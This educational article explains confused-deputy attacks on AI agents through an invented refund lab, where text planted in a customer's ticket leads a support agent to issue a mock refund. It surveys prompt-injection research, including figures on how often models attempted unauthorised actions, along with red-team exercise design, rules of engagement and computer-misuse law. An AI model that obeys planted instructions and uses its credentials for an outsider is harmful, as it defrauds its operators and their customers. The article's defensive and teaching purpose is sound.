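# Reproducing and Classifying a Confused-Deputy Exploit in an AI Security Lab

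## AI agents, red teams and blue teams

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, because it doesn't track whose authority each request should use. Authority here means what a person or program can do to a resource with the credentials it holds, such as passwords and access keys. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 to describe a compiler that overwrote a billing file for a user who had no permission to change it. The same failure now occurs in AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as produce text. An agent that reads emails from strangers while holding its owner's passwords is clearly at risk. Security labs train people to defend such systems by giving them a working attack of this kind to reproduce and classify, then having them fix the flaw it exploits.

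### How an agent acts

A language model alone produces text and nothing else. Whatever an agent does to the outside world goes through ordinary software around the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives nearly the same one for its Claude models:

1. The software assembles a prompt out of the operator's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. It converts the whole into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model takes as input.
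2. The model produces more tokens. These form either a final answer or a tool call, which is a written request with a tool's name and argument values (a lookup tool and an order number, say).
3. The software carries out the tool call, using whatever credentials it has stored for that tool.
4. The software adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

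Anthropic wrote that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and the results of each call, but not the code behind the tool, so a payment key can sit in that code without entering the prompt. This protects the key from theft but not from misuse, because anyone who can influence which tool call the model writes can cause the key to be used without seeing it.

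Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that four different parties may be involved in one tool call: the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. The service may see only a valid key. Somebody therefore has to build an authorization check, in which software decides whether a particular request may go ahead, but it is easy to assume that somebody else has done it. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. Many such tools exist, and Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created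 between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Prompt injection

The result returned in step 4 may be a web page, an email or a customer's complaint, so it may contain text written by anyone. Prompt injection is text that makes a model act on instructions its operator or user did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the attack direct when the user types the text in and indirect when the text is in material the model reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that asks for an interview to be approved, and the model treats the line as an order.

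This works because the model receives everything as one stream of tokens. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are parts of the same sequence, and the model works by predicting what comes next. Developers do label the parts. In OpenAI's scheme, as Bolin describes it, each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with the system's instructions ranked above the user's. But the labels are also part of the model's input, and the model tends to follow them but doesn't always. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a text, and found that the text's style counted for more than its label. Text that imitated a trusted role had much the same internal representation as text that really came from that role. The degree of confusion also predicted whether an attack would succeed,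 before the model had begun its reply.

David C doubts that prompt injection can be fixed for good. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers fixed that with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from treating the input as a command. He thinks a language model has no such division between commands and input, and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

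Some evidence suggests that the single stream is a design choice. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on two small open models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, in versions with separate streams for the system's instructions, the user's input and the model's response. It reports that attacks succeeded less often against these versions than against single-stream versions of the same models on nearly every injection benchmark, without any security training. That is encouraging, but a lower success rate does not guarantee that an attack will fail, and the experiment had no separate stream for tool results, where a customer's text would arrive.

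For current agents, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) largely agrees with David C that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but do not create a hard security boundary. Filters for suspicious phrases do not create one either, since an attacker can always reword. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion fraudsters use on people. Such attacks may contain no telltale phrase to catch. David C advises developers to assume that some injections will get through and to use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do when one does.

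### The refund lab

The refund lab is an invented case that combines these elements. A shop's support agent reads customers' tickets and can issue refunds with a mock payment key, so no real money moves. A staff member who is allowed to order refunds asks the agent to summarise a ticket. The customer who wrote the ticket is not allowed to order refunds, but has planted an instruction in it to issue one. The model responds by calling the refund tool, and the software executes the call with the key. A check of the staff member's permission to order refunds would allow the call, even though the staff member wanted only a summary.

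Security people distinguish between a weakness, a vulnerability and an exploit. For example, hiding a spare key near the front door is a weakness, a type of flaw that can occur at any house. The key under the mat at 14 Mill Lane is a vulnerability, an instance of that flaw in one place. Lifting the mat and unlocking the door is an exploit, a procedure that uses the vulnerability.

The first two definitions follow the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, a US research organisation, which explains its public list of weaknesses. The third follows common usage because MITRE's *CWE Glossary* has no entry for "exploit". MITRE adds that one weakness can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities in many products.

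In the refund lab, the weakness is the confused deputy. The vulnerability is that this agent's software executes any refund call the model writes, no matter whose words led to it. The exploit is the ticket with the planted text. A defender who only deletes the ticket leaves the vulnerability in place, so the next customer to plant such text would get a refund too. Repairing this agent does nothing for the shop's other agents, which may well have the same weakness.

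### Who takes part, and in what kind of test

The glossary published by NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team* as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack. The group aims to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and what works against it. The *blue team* defends, but NIST also uses the name for specialists who examine a customer's network and recommend repairs. A blue team in the refund lab does some of both, since it has to diagnose the agent as well as protect it.

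The exercise lead is the person or group that sets the rules for the red and blue teams, watches both and can stop the exercise. NIST's *White Team* entry describes this role as a referee who enforces the rules, settles problems, keeps the exercise from disrupting the defender's real work and normally draws the lessons at the end. The referee also helps write the rules of engagement, a document that records permission, scope, limits, contacts and stopping conditions before a test starts. European financial regulators assign many of these duties to a "control team" inside the institution being tested.

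How much the blue team knows beforehand changes what a test can measure. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) covers red team tests on live production systems, in which the active attack lasts at least twelve weeks and the blue team does not know that a test is under way. Such a test can show whether anyone notices an attack, which an announced exercise cannot. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) considers the risk that an uninformed blue team overreacts. It might disrupt a critical service while trying to contain the attack, or call the police. The control team can then propose telling the blue team about the test and continuing it openly.

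Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two teams work together in a purple team exercise, in which the blue team is fully informed. The *ART Purple Team Guide* (2026) from the Dutch central bank (DNB) offers a one-day version and a longer one that often takes two or three days in practice. The red team replays its attack step by step and explains its methods, while the blue team practises detection and response. Both teams record what went wrong. The refund lab begins at this cooperative stage, on a system built for the purpose. It is a good setting for learning how the attack works and how to repair the agent, but it is not evidence that the shop's staff would have spotted the false refund on a busy day.

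"Red teaming" in AI also has a looser meaning, often probing a chatbot for harmful answers. There, the attacker is usually the user, the failure is a piece of text, and somebody has to judge how harmful it is. In the refund lab, the user is innocent and the attacker is a third party who never speaks to the agent. The failure is an action, which testers can detect by checking whether the mock payment system has a refund on record.

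*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by the security company Gray Swan and co-authors, some of them at Meta, reports on a public competition that tested agents for this kind of failure. In the competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

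Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the exact figures are out of date. Even the lowest figure understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. If each ticket had an independent 0.5% chance of working, a customer who filed 200 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one refund. Gray Swan has continued to run such contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model developer's account of its own testing, lists rounds up to August 2026. The harms that contestants try to cause include unintended financial transactions, as in the refund lab.

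The exercise starts with permission to test, which is consent from someone entitled to give it to attack a named system. The exercise lead then fixes the scope, meaning the systems, accounts, data, actions and times that the permission covers. The red team hands over the exploit and whatever the blue team needs to run it. The blue team reproduces the failure, which means causing it again under stated conditions, with evidence that it has the reported cause. It then classifies the weakness, repairs the agent and runs the exploit again. DNB treats this final replay as optional. The refund lab requires it and requires more than one run, because an attack that works only some of the time can fail by chance even if the weakness remains.

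## What a confused deputy is

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He dates the events to around 1977. Later work on the subject mostly develops details of this story, including the repairs that failed.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user running the compiler could name a file for it to write debugging output to.

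Hardy and his colleagues wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. For this, the compiler needed permission to write in SYSX. They gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. But SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. The rest happened in five steps:

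1. A user learned the name of the billing file.
2. The user ran the compiler and gave that name as the destination for the debugging output.
3. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, with a request to open the file for writing.
4. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
5. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

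The operating system applied its rule correctly, and the compiler put the output where the user asked. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant harm, but the failure would be the same either way.

He considers and rejects three ways of making the compiler check the file name. It could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the programmers wrote this part of the compiler before the name SYSX existed, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. All three checks fail because a file name doesn't show whether the person who typed it has any right to the file.

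The debugging code was originally correct. Hardy says it became incorrect when he and his colleagues added the licence so that the compiler could record statistics. To notice the danger, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The refund lab's agent could go wrong in the same way. A planted instruction can do little damage through an agent that only reads tickets, but it can do more if someone adds a refund tool for an unrelated reason.

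Changing the operating system's rules did not work well either. Each new clause that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that legitimately needed the access. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

His diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence. It was supposed to use the licence to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output. But a request to open a file had no place to specify which authority the compiler was using. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence for SYSX and the file was in SYSX.

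Tymshare then added a system call (a program's request to the operating system) to "switch hats", which let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler requested BILL "by the authority vested in me by my invoker", the operating system would now refuse. This fixed the compiler, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also held authority over things other than files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required were spread across the system.

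### Capabilities and access lists

He preferred to solve this with capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to some other file, and the compiler would use it to write the output. A user without a capability to BILL would have none to give, even if they knew the file's name.

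A dishonest guest can trick a hotel porter who has a master key and opens whichever room a guest names. The guest only has to name someone else's room. If the porter has no master key and opens rooms only with the key the guest hands him, the trick fails, and he doesn't need to check a guest list.

Hardy had a stake in capabilities because he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system, KeyKOS, on them and held a patent on some of its features. He reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, but his article gives no measurements.

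An access list is the more familiar arrangement, in which each resource has a list of who may use it. Access lists and capabilities can both be shown in a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each file, and the permitted actions in the cells. An access list is one column of the table, stored with the file, and a set of capabilities is one row, stored with the program. Many people have thought the two arrangements equivalent because they contain the same information.

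Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), argue that this is a mistake because the table leaves out how a program refers to a file. With access lists, a program needs a separate way to refer to a file, such as its name, and people can pass on the name without having any right to the file. A capability can both refer to the file and carry the right to use it. They call this property "no designation without authority", and argue that no access-list system can have it.

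They also introduce the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A program that opens a file on Unix presents no particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails. The compiler's licence was ambient, and so is the refund lab's mock payment key, which the surrounding software attaches to any refund call the model writes.

Miller and colleagues claim that capabilities, by removing ambient authority, make it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but do not guarantee it. A deputy that tries every capability it holds until one works is as easy to fool as one with ambient authority. According to Miller and colleagues, the common form of the attack, in which someone names a resource they have no right to, cannot happen when reference and authority are inseparable.

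### Why capabilities are not always enough

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks. They use a very small programming language in which every storage location has an owner and every piece of code runs with a fixed level of authority. A program has a gap where the attacker can insert any code, which runs with the attacker's own low authority. The attacker wants to change a given set of locations.

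The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker inserts, each of those locations satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- No adversary control: the location would have ended up with the same value if the attacker had inserted any other code.
- Direct adversary write: the attacker could have put that value there alone, with code running on the attacker's own authority.

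In simplified notation, let V(c) be the final value of a location when the whole program runs with the attacker's code c, and let D(c) be its final value when c runs alone. For every c that lets the program finish, and for every location in the set, the definition requires that

(V(c′) = V(c) for every c′) or (D(c″) = V(c) for some c″).

In a confused-deputy attack, the attacker's code must change the result, or there has been no attack. The attacker must also be unable to produce that result alone, because otherwise there would be no need for a deputy.

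The compiler fails both conditions. The contents of BILL depend on the program the attacker submits for compilation, and the attacker could not have written to BILL directly. When Rajani and colleagues run the same example under capability rules, the attacker's code cannot obtain a reference to BILL, so the attack fails.

Then they give examples of attacks that capabilities do not stop. In one, the deputy copies a number from a location that the attacker may write to into a protected location. If the attacker writes 42, the protected location ends up with 42, and likewise for 41. The attacker never refers to the protected location, because the deputy has held a reference to it from the start. They suggest that this could model SQL injection through a web server. In another example, the deputy writes either 41 or 42, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. Here the deputy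 copies nothing from the attacker, who only determines which branch of the program runs.

Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, whereas handing over a reference to BILL is explicit designation. They prove that capabilities do prevent all confused deputy attacks under strong restrictions, which in effect keep the deputy from ever possessing a reference to a protected location that the attacker wants to change. They acknowledge that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A deputy can't do much of its work without access to anything valuable.

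The refund lab is a case of implicit designation. The agent already has a refund tool, and the customer's ticket influences whether and how the agent calls it, without supplying a reference to the payment system. Replacing the payment key with a capability to issue refunds would change nothing if the agent still held that capability while reading tickets. Giving the agent only a capability to read this one ticket would prevent the false refund, but only by removing the authority to issue refunds, which some agents need.

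For this reason, Surapani and colleagues go too far when they write that under a strict capability discipline "the confused deputy cannot arise." They are more convincing when they warn that a capability as broad as "email API" still grants too much, and they found no agent framework that enforced the discipline from end to end. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if an agent may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, a monitor that checks capabilities but ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent a leak.

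Tracking provenance, meaning where each value came from, does work in the small language. Every value carries a label for the lowest level of authority that has influenced it, including by affecting which branch of the program ran. The system blocks a write to a protected location if the value's label is too low. Rajani and colleagues prove that the full version of provenance tracking stops every confused deputy attack without restrictions on the program. It takes more computation and also blocks some harmless programs.

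The definition needs some exceptions. The compiler's customers, for instance, legitimately influence the billing file when they submit a longer program. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark part of a program as *endorsed*, which exempts it from the definition. The mark records a decision that outsiders may influence a particular result in a particular way. A shop has to make similar decisions, since customers are supposed to be able to ask for refunds.

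### Whose permission matters

The definition from 2016 covers only writing, so an agent that reveals a secret falls outside it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer a condition for agents that covers both. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, in which (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. An agent's action on some target is a confused deputy attack when

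(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In a confused-deputy exploit, the user has no right to the resource, but the agent does, and the agent acts on it. The user is the person who started the task and whose identity the system has confirmed.

Their example is an employee who logs in and asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, so (employee, database) ∉ R. The agent has access because it does administrative work, so (agent, database) ∈ R. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy, because it should have used the employee's permissions, not its own. If the head of personnel had access and made the same request, the first half of the condition would be false and the same query would be fine.

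Under this condition, the refund lab exploit is not a confused deputy attack. The authenticated user is the staff member, who may order refunds, so (staff member, refunds) ∈ R. Siu and colleagues would classify it as indirect prompt injection, which in their framework requires that text from an unauthenticated source caused the action and that the action does not serve the user's task. In one of their examples, which is very close to the refund lab, an agent is summarising customers' emails, and one of the emails tells it to send out all the customer data.

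Others count such cases as confused deputies. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security gaps in multi-agent systems, defines the confused deputy as an agent that has legitimate authority but is manipulated by injected content into serving the attacker's goal. David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" is also about prompt injection.

The disagreement is over who goes in the first position of the pair. Siu and colleagues put the logged-in user there. If we instead put the person whose words selected the action there, then (customer, refunds) ∉ R and (agent, refunds) ∈ R, so the refund lab meets the condition. We can't settle this from Hardy's story, because the person who ran the compiler also named the billing file. But Hardy diagnosed the problem as the compiler using one party's authority for another party's purpose, and the agent does the same with the customer's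 refund. The narrower reading is also less useful in practice, because a defense based on it would check the user's permissions, which would protect the salaries but allow the false refund.

Checking whether an action serves the user's task would catch the false refund in the lab, where the staff member wanted only a summary. The check would help less if the staff member had said "sort out this ticket", since a refund could well be part of that. Siu and colleagues note that the source of an instruction matters separately. In their example, a recipe page includes an instruction for the agent to charge the ingredients to a particular one of the user's payment cards. The purchase serves the task, but the user should have chosen the card.

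However, their combined formula for a secure action doesn't quite capture this. Its clause on sources accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. Another clause already requires every action to serve the task, so the clause on sources can never be the only one that fails. The recipe page's instruction would pass the clause on sources.

### A three-part test

These definitions suggest a test that doesn't depend on who is logged in. An incident has the structure of a confused deputy attack if:

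1. The attacker cannot do the act directly.
2. The deputy can.
3. The attacker's input selects the act.

The first and third parts are Rajani and colleagues' two conditions, reversed to describe an attack. Siu and colleagues state the second part explicitly in their condition. "Selects" means that the act would have been different if the attacker's input had been different and everything else the same.

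| Case | Attacker cannot do it directly | Deputy can | Attacker's input selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund lab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen password | No | There is no deputy | Not applicable |
| Bribed clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-site request forgery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbroken chatbot without tools | Not applicable | No | Yes |

A thief who logs in with a stolen password acts directly. The system mistakes the thief for the owner, but no intermediate program uses its own authority on the thief's behalf. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore lists the theft and reuse of credentials as a separate threat. A confused-deputy attack can still lead to credential theft. For example, a planted instruction might make an agent post its own access key on a public page, where the attacker finds it and uses it. Replacing the key would lock the attacker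 out, but the agent could be led to post the new one too.

The bribed clerk passes all three parts of the test even though he isn't confused. The briber can't issue the permit, the clerk can, and the bribe determines which permit he issues. But the clerk knows who is asking and that this person has no right to the permit. Rajani and colleagues use endorsement to separate a confused deputy from one that acts on an attacker's authority "on purpose". The test therefore identifies cases where an outsider has used a deputy's authority, and we still have to establish that the deputy failed to distinguish between its masters. This matters for the remedy, because clearer labels on incoming requests would help an honest clerk who mixes up his paperwork but wouldn't stop a corrupt one.

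With a language model, this last step can be hard, because a defender who sees only the refund can't tell whether the model was misled or tampered with. A model that someone has tampered with so that a certain phrase triggers a refund is closer to the bribed clerk. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, points out that a tampered model and a misled one can produce the same tool call, and that a check on the call would treat them identically.

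Rajani and colleagues name cross-site request forgery, an attack on web users, as a common example of a confused deputy. A woman logs in to her bank, and the bank's site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her session. While still logged in, she visits a page that the attacker controls. The page makes her browser send the bank a request to transfer money, and the browser attaches the cookie automatically. If the bank's site has no further protection, it accepts the session as valid and makes the transfer. The attacker could not have sent the request with her cookie, but the attacker's page chose the request that her browser sent. Of the four cases, this is the nearest to the refund lab, because in both an innocent person with the right permissions only looks at something an attacker wrote.

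A user jailbreaks a chatbot by getting it to produce text it should refuse to produce, such as instructions for making a weapon. Without tools or credentials, the chatbot has no authority to misuse, so it fails the second part. Siu and colleagues define a jailbreak as a request for something the model should not do for anyone, whereas the salary query would be fine if the right person made it. The distinction is less clear if the chatbot's instructions contain a company secret that the user can't read directly but can get the chatbot to repeat. That looks much like a confused deputy, even though Siu and colleagues class the extraction of such instructions as direct prompt injection.

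### What is different about an agent

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between an agent and the deputies of older operating systems. An agent receives the attacker's request as content inside a document or an email, rather than as an explicit call. The chain of authority runs through several people, programs and services. The agent's decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on the prompt.

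Tymshare's compiler received the name of the debugging file in a place reserved for it, so its programmers could be sure that the name came from the user. They only lacked a way to connect the name to the user's authority, and the call to switch hats provided one. In the refund lab, the model receives the staff member's request and the customer's ticket in one stream of tokens. If the developers gave the model a tool for switching hats, the planted text could influence which hat it chose, so software outside the model would have to make the choice.

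That software can identify which tool returned the ticket, but not which part of the model's input led to a given tool call. Siu and colleagues describe this as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Without a solution, the cautious way to apply provenance tracking is to assume that the ticket has influenced everything the model writes after reading it. This would block the false refund, but also every legitimate refund the agent proposed after reading a complaint, unless someone had endorsed that kind of influence.

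A long chain of authority makes the problem worse because restrictions can get lost along the way. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which an agent without permission makes a request and an agent with permission accepts it as legitimate. It describes language models as especially prone to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

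Finally, there is the element of chance. The compiler would have overwritten BILL every time. Siu and colleagues write an agent's next action as a random draw,

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ),

where f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of actions and results so far, and Mₜ is the agent's stored memory. The planted text is in Trₜ₋₁, along with everything else the tools have returned. The same ticket can therefore produce a refund on one run and an ordinary summary on the next.

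This complicates the third part of the test. With the compiler, one could change the attacker's input and see whether the result changed. With an agent, the result may change anyway, so the comparison has to be between probabilities:

P(refund | ticket with the planted text) > P(refund | same ticket without it).

Mellafe Zuvic reports that such probabilities vary widely. In tests of 27 models, the planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time and the 15 flagship models 18.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, and GPT-4o mini always did. Wording also mattered a great deal. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3% of trials when the planted text was crude, and in all of them when it was fitted to the task. These results come from one independent researcher, who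 divided the models into tiers himself and gave no confidence interval for the difference between the tiers. He counted attempts, and ran the tests in a sandbox where no attempt could do damage.

The outcome of an attempt is much less random. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three software packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can call. He calls this "capability gating", although a tool on an allowed list is not a capability in Hardy's sense. By default, none checked whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, was authorised. To demonstrate the gap, he bypassed the model and gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a mock merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code carried it out.

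## Permission to test: who can give it

If Mellafe Zuvic had redirected a real merchant's payouts instead of a mock merchant's, he would have been attacking a real business and would have needed permission to test from someone entitled to give it.

Having access to a system is not permission to test it. A developer at the shop may have a password for the payment system, but the shop gave it to her to maintain the system, not attack it. Good intentions are not permission either. In Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* (2026), Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, describes how police came to his door after his research was mistakenly tied to the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack.

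The weakest substitute for permission is a sentence in a prompt or ticket saying the test is approved. A customer who wants a free refund can type that sentence as easily as a red team can, and the model receives the same tokens either way. Permission has to exist before the test and outside the conversation, in a form other people can check. Whether an AI assistant should ever believe such a claim is a separate, ethical question.

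### What each party can consent to

A typical agent involves at least four parties, none of whom can consent to testing for the others: the company that deploys it, the provider of the model, the owners of the services it connects to, and the people whose data it holds.

The deploying company controls its own accounts and the agent's instructions and code. It can let a red team attack all of these, but the person who gives permission must have the authority to do so, which a support manager may not have. The company can't permit an attack on its payment provider, even though its agent holds a valid key, because the key only entitles the company to use the provider's service as a customer.

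The model provider controls the model and the account through which the company reaches it. The provider can agree to receive attack text and promise not to close the account that sends it. The company can't make that promise, so an exercise it fully approved might still get the account suspended, which would also stop any production agent that depends on it. A provider's invitation to attack its model doesn't give anyone permission to attack the shops that use it.

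Under NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, if part of the system under test sits on a third party's network, the owner of that network usually has to consent in writing too. NIST treats systems shared by several organisations similarly. Using a mock service instead of a connected one avoids the need for this extra consent, which is one reason the refund lab has a mock payment key.

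A customer can let testers read her ticket, but she can't consent for the neighbour she complains about in it or authorize an attack on the shop's software. The shop holds her ticket to answer it, and it isn't clear that this purpose covers showing it to a red team. NIST wants the legal department to deal with privacy before the test begins. If a test could expose personal information to unauthorized people, NIST suggests considering a non-production system with false data.

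An attack that runs from a ticket through the model to a payment can involve all four parties, so permission for the whole attack is only as broad as the narrowest consent among those involved.

### Rules of engagement

The NIST guide SP 800-115 (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) includes a template for rules of engagement. According to the guide, rules of engagement set out what the testers will do, as an ordinary assessment plan does, but also authorise activities that the organisation's policies usually forbid, such as breaking into its systems. The template is advice, and organisations may arrange the items as they like.

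| Item in the template | What NIST asks for | Example from the refund lab |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Purpose, parties, boundaries, assumptions, limitations, and risks with ways to reduce them | Find out whether text in a ticket can cause a mock refund |
| Personnel | Names of all testers and key staff, with contacts for management and incident response | Red team, blue team and exercise lead |
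| Schedule and site | Dates, milestones, permitted hours, and the places from which testers may work | Working hours, from the lab only |
| Equipment | Hardware, approved tools, and a way to tell the testers' systems from the organisation's | Named lab machines |
| Communication | How and how often the parties will be in touch | A short meeting each day |
| Incidents | When to halt, what to do if the test does damage or a real attacker appears, whom to call, and how to resume | Halt if a real customer's name appears |
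| Targets | Systems that testers may attack, and an "exclude list" of those they may not | The lab agent is a target; the shop's live agent is excluded |
| Execution | Permitted and forbidden activities, and what happens afterwards to any files the testers create | Testers may write invented tickets and must delete them |
| Data handling | How to gather, store, send and destroy test data | Treat the working exploit as sensitive |
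| Reporting | What each report contains and when it is due | A record of every run |
| Signatures | At least the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management | Both, plus the owner of any outside service |

NIST says forbidden activities should be described unambiguously. Testers need specific permission to depart from the document, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or whoever is in command. NIST also recommends involving lawyers in every intrusive test, and suggests a one- or two-page memorandum that testers can show to staff who question them. The memorandum lists what the testers may do and whom to call, so staff can check what the testers tell them.

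NIST's 2008 template for rules of engagement identifies a target mainly by its network address, but an agent can get a new model or a refund tool overnight without changing its address. The rules for testing an agent should therefore also name the model version, the instructions, the tools and the credentials those tools use. They should set the number of runs too, because a planted ticket may work only some of the time and the model provider might mistake repeated attempts for abuse. Cleanup has to cover the agent's stored memory as well as files, because any planted text left behind might cause a refund months later, after permission to test has ended.

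### The law in the United States

The main federal statute on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which carries both civil and criminal penalties. According to Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, the Supreme Court narrowed the law's criminal reach in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had been paid to search a licence-plate database. The court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. Technical access can therefore matter a good deal in a criminal case, even if nobody gave the person permission to test.

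In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The findings must be used primarily to improve the safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users.

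Suppose a researcher plants text in a ticket at a real shop, without permission, to see whether the shop's agent will pay her. If she keeps the money, she will struggle to argue that she acted solely to test the agent. Her case is much stronger if the text only asks the agent to repeat a harmless marker. In both cases, a prosecutor decides afterwards whether her conduct was acceptable, which permission to test would have settled in advance.

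The policy also gives testers limited protection. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) points out that it can't be used as a defence in court and doesn't prevent civil suits. It is guidance to federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors need not follow it. But Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) reports that the department will also decline most cases that rest only on a breach of contractual limits on access. A tester who only breaks a model provider's usage rules is therefore more likely to lose an account than to face federal charges.

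### The law in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent policy for researchers to rely on. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if three things are true:

1. The person causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data held in any computer.
2. The access is unauthorised.
3. The person knows this at the time.

The attempt doesn't have to succeed, since the first element requires only intent. Motive doesn't appear among the elements at all.

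"Unauthorised" here refers to people's consent, not to a software authorization check. Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, as originally enacted, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent to that kind of access from someone who is. This wording fits the refund lab rather well, because a shop consents to customers sending it tickets but not to their operating its refund tool. Parliament wrote the section long before software could act on a written complaint, and a court would have to decide whether someone who plants text in a ticket has tried to "secure access" to that tool.

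Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* creates a separate offence of making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse. A red team that hands over a working exploit therefore has good reason to keep the signed rules of engagement with it.

The government has promised reform. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged a statutory defence for researchers, and the King's Speech of May 2026 placed reform of the Act in a National Security Bill. The details have disappointed many in the field. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relies on people briefed on the plans, reports these limits:

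- The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real.
- They would have to carry out the tests personally, and the plans don't address tests by AI agents.
- Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, roughly 0.4% of the sector's workforce.

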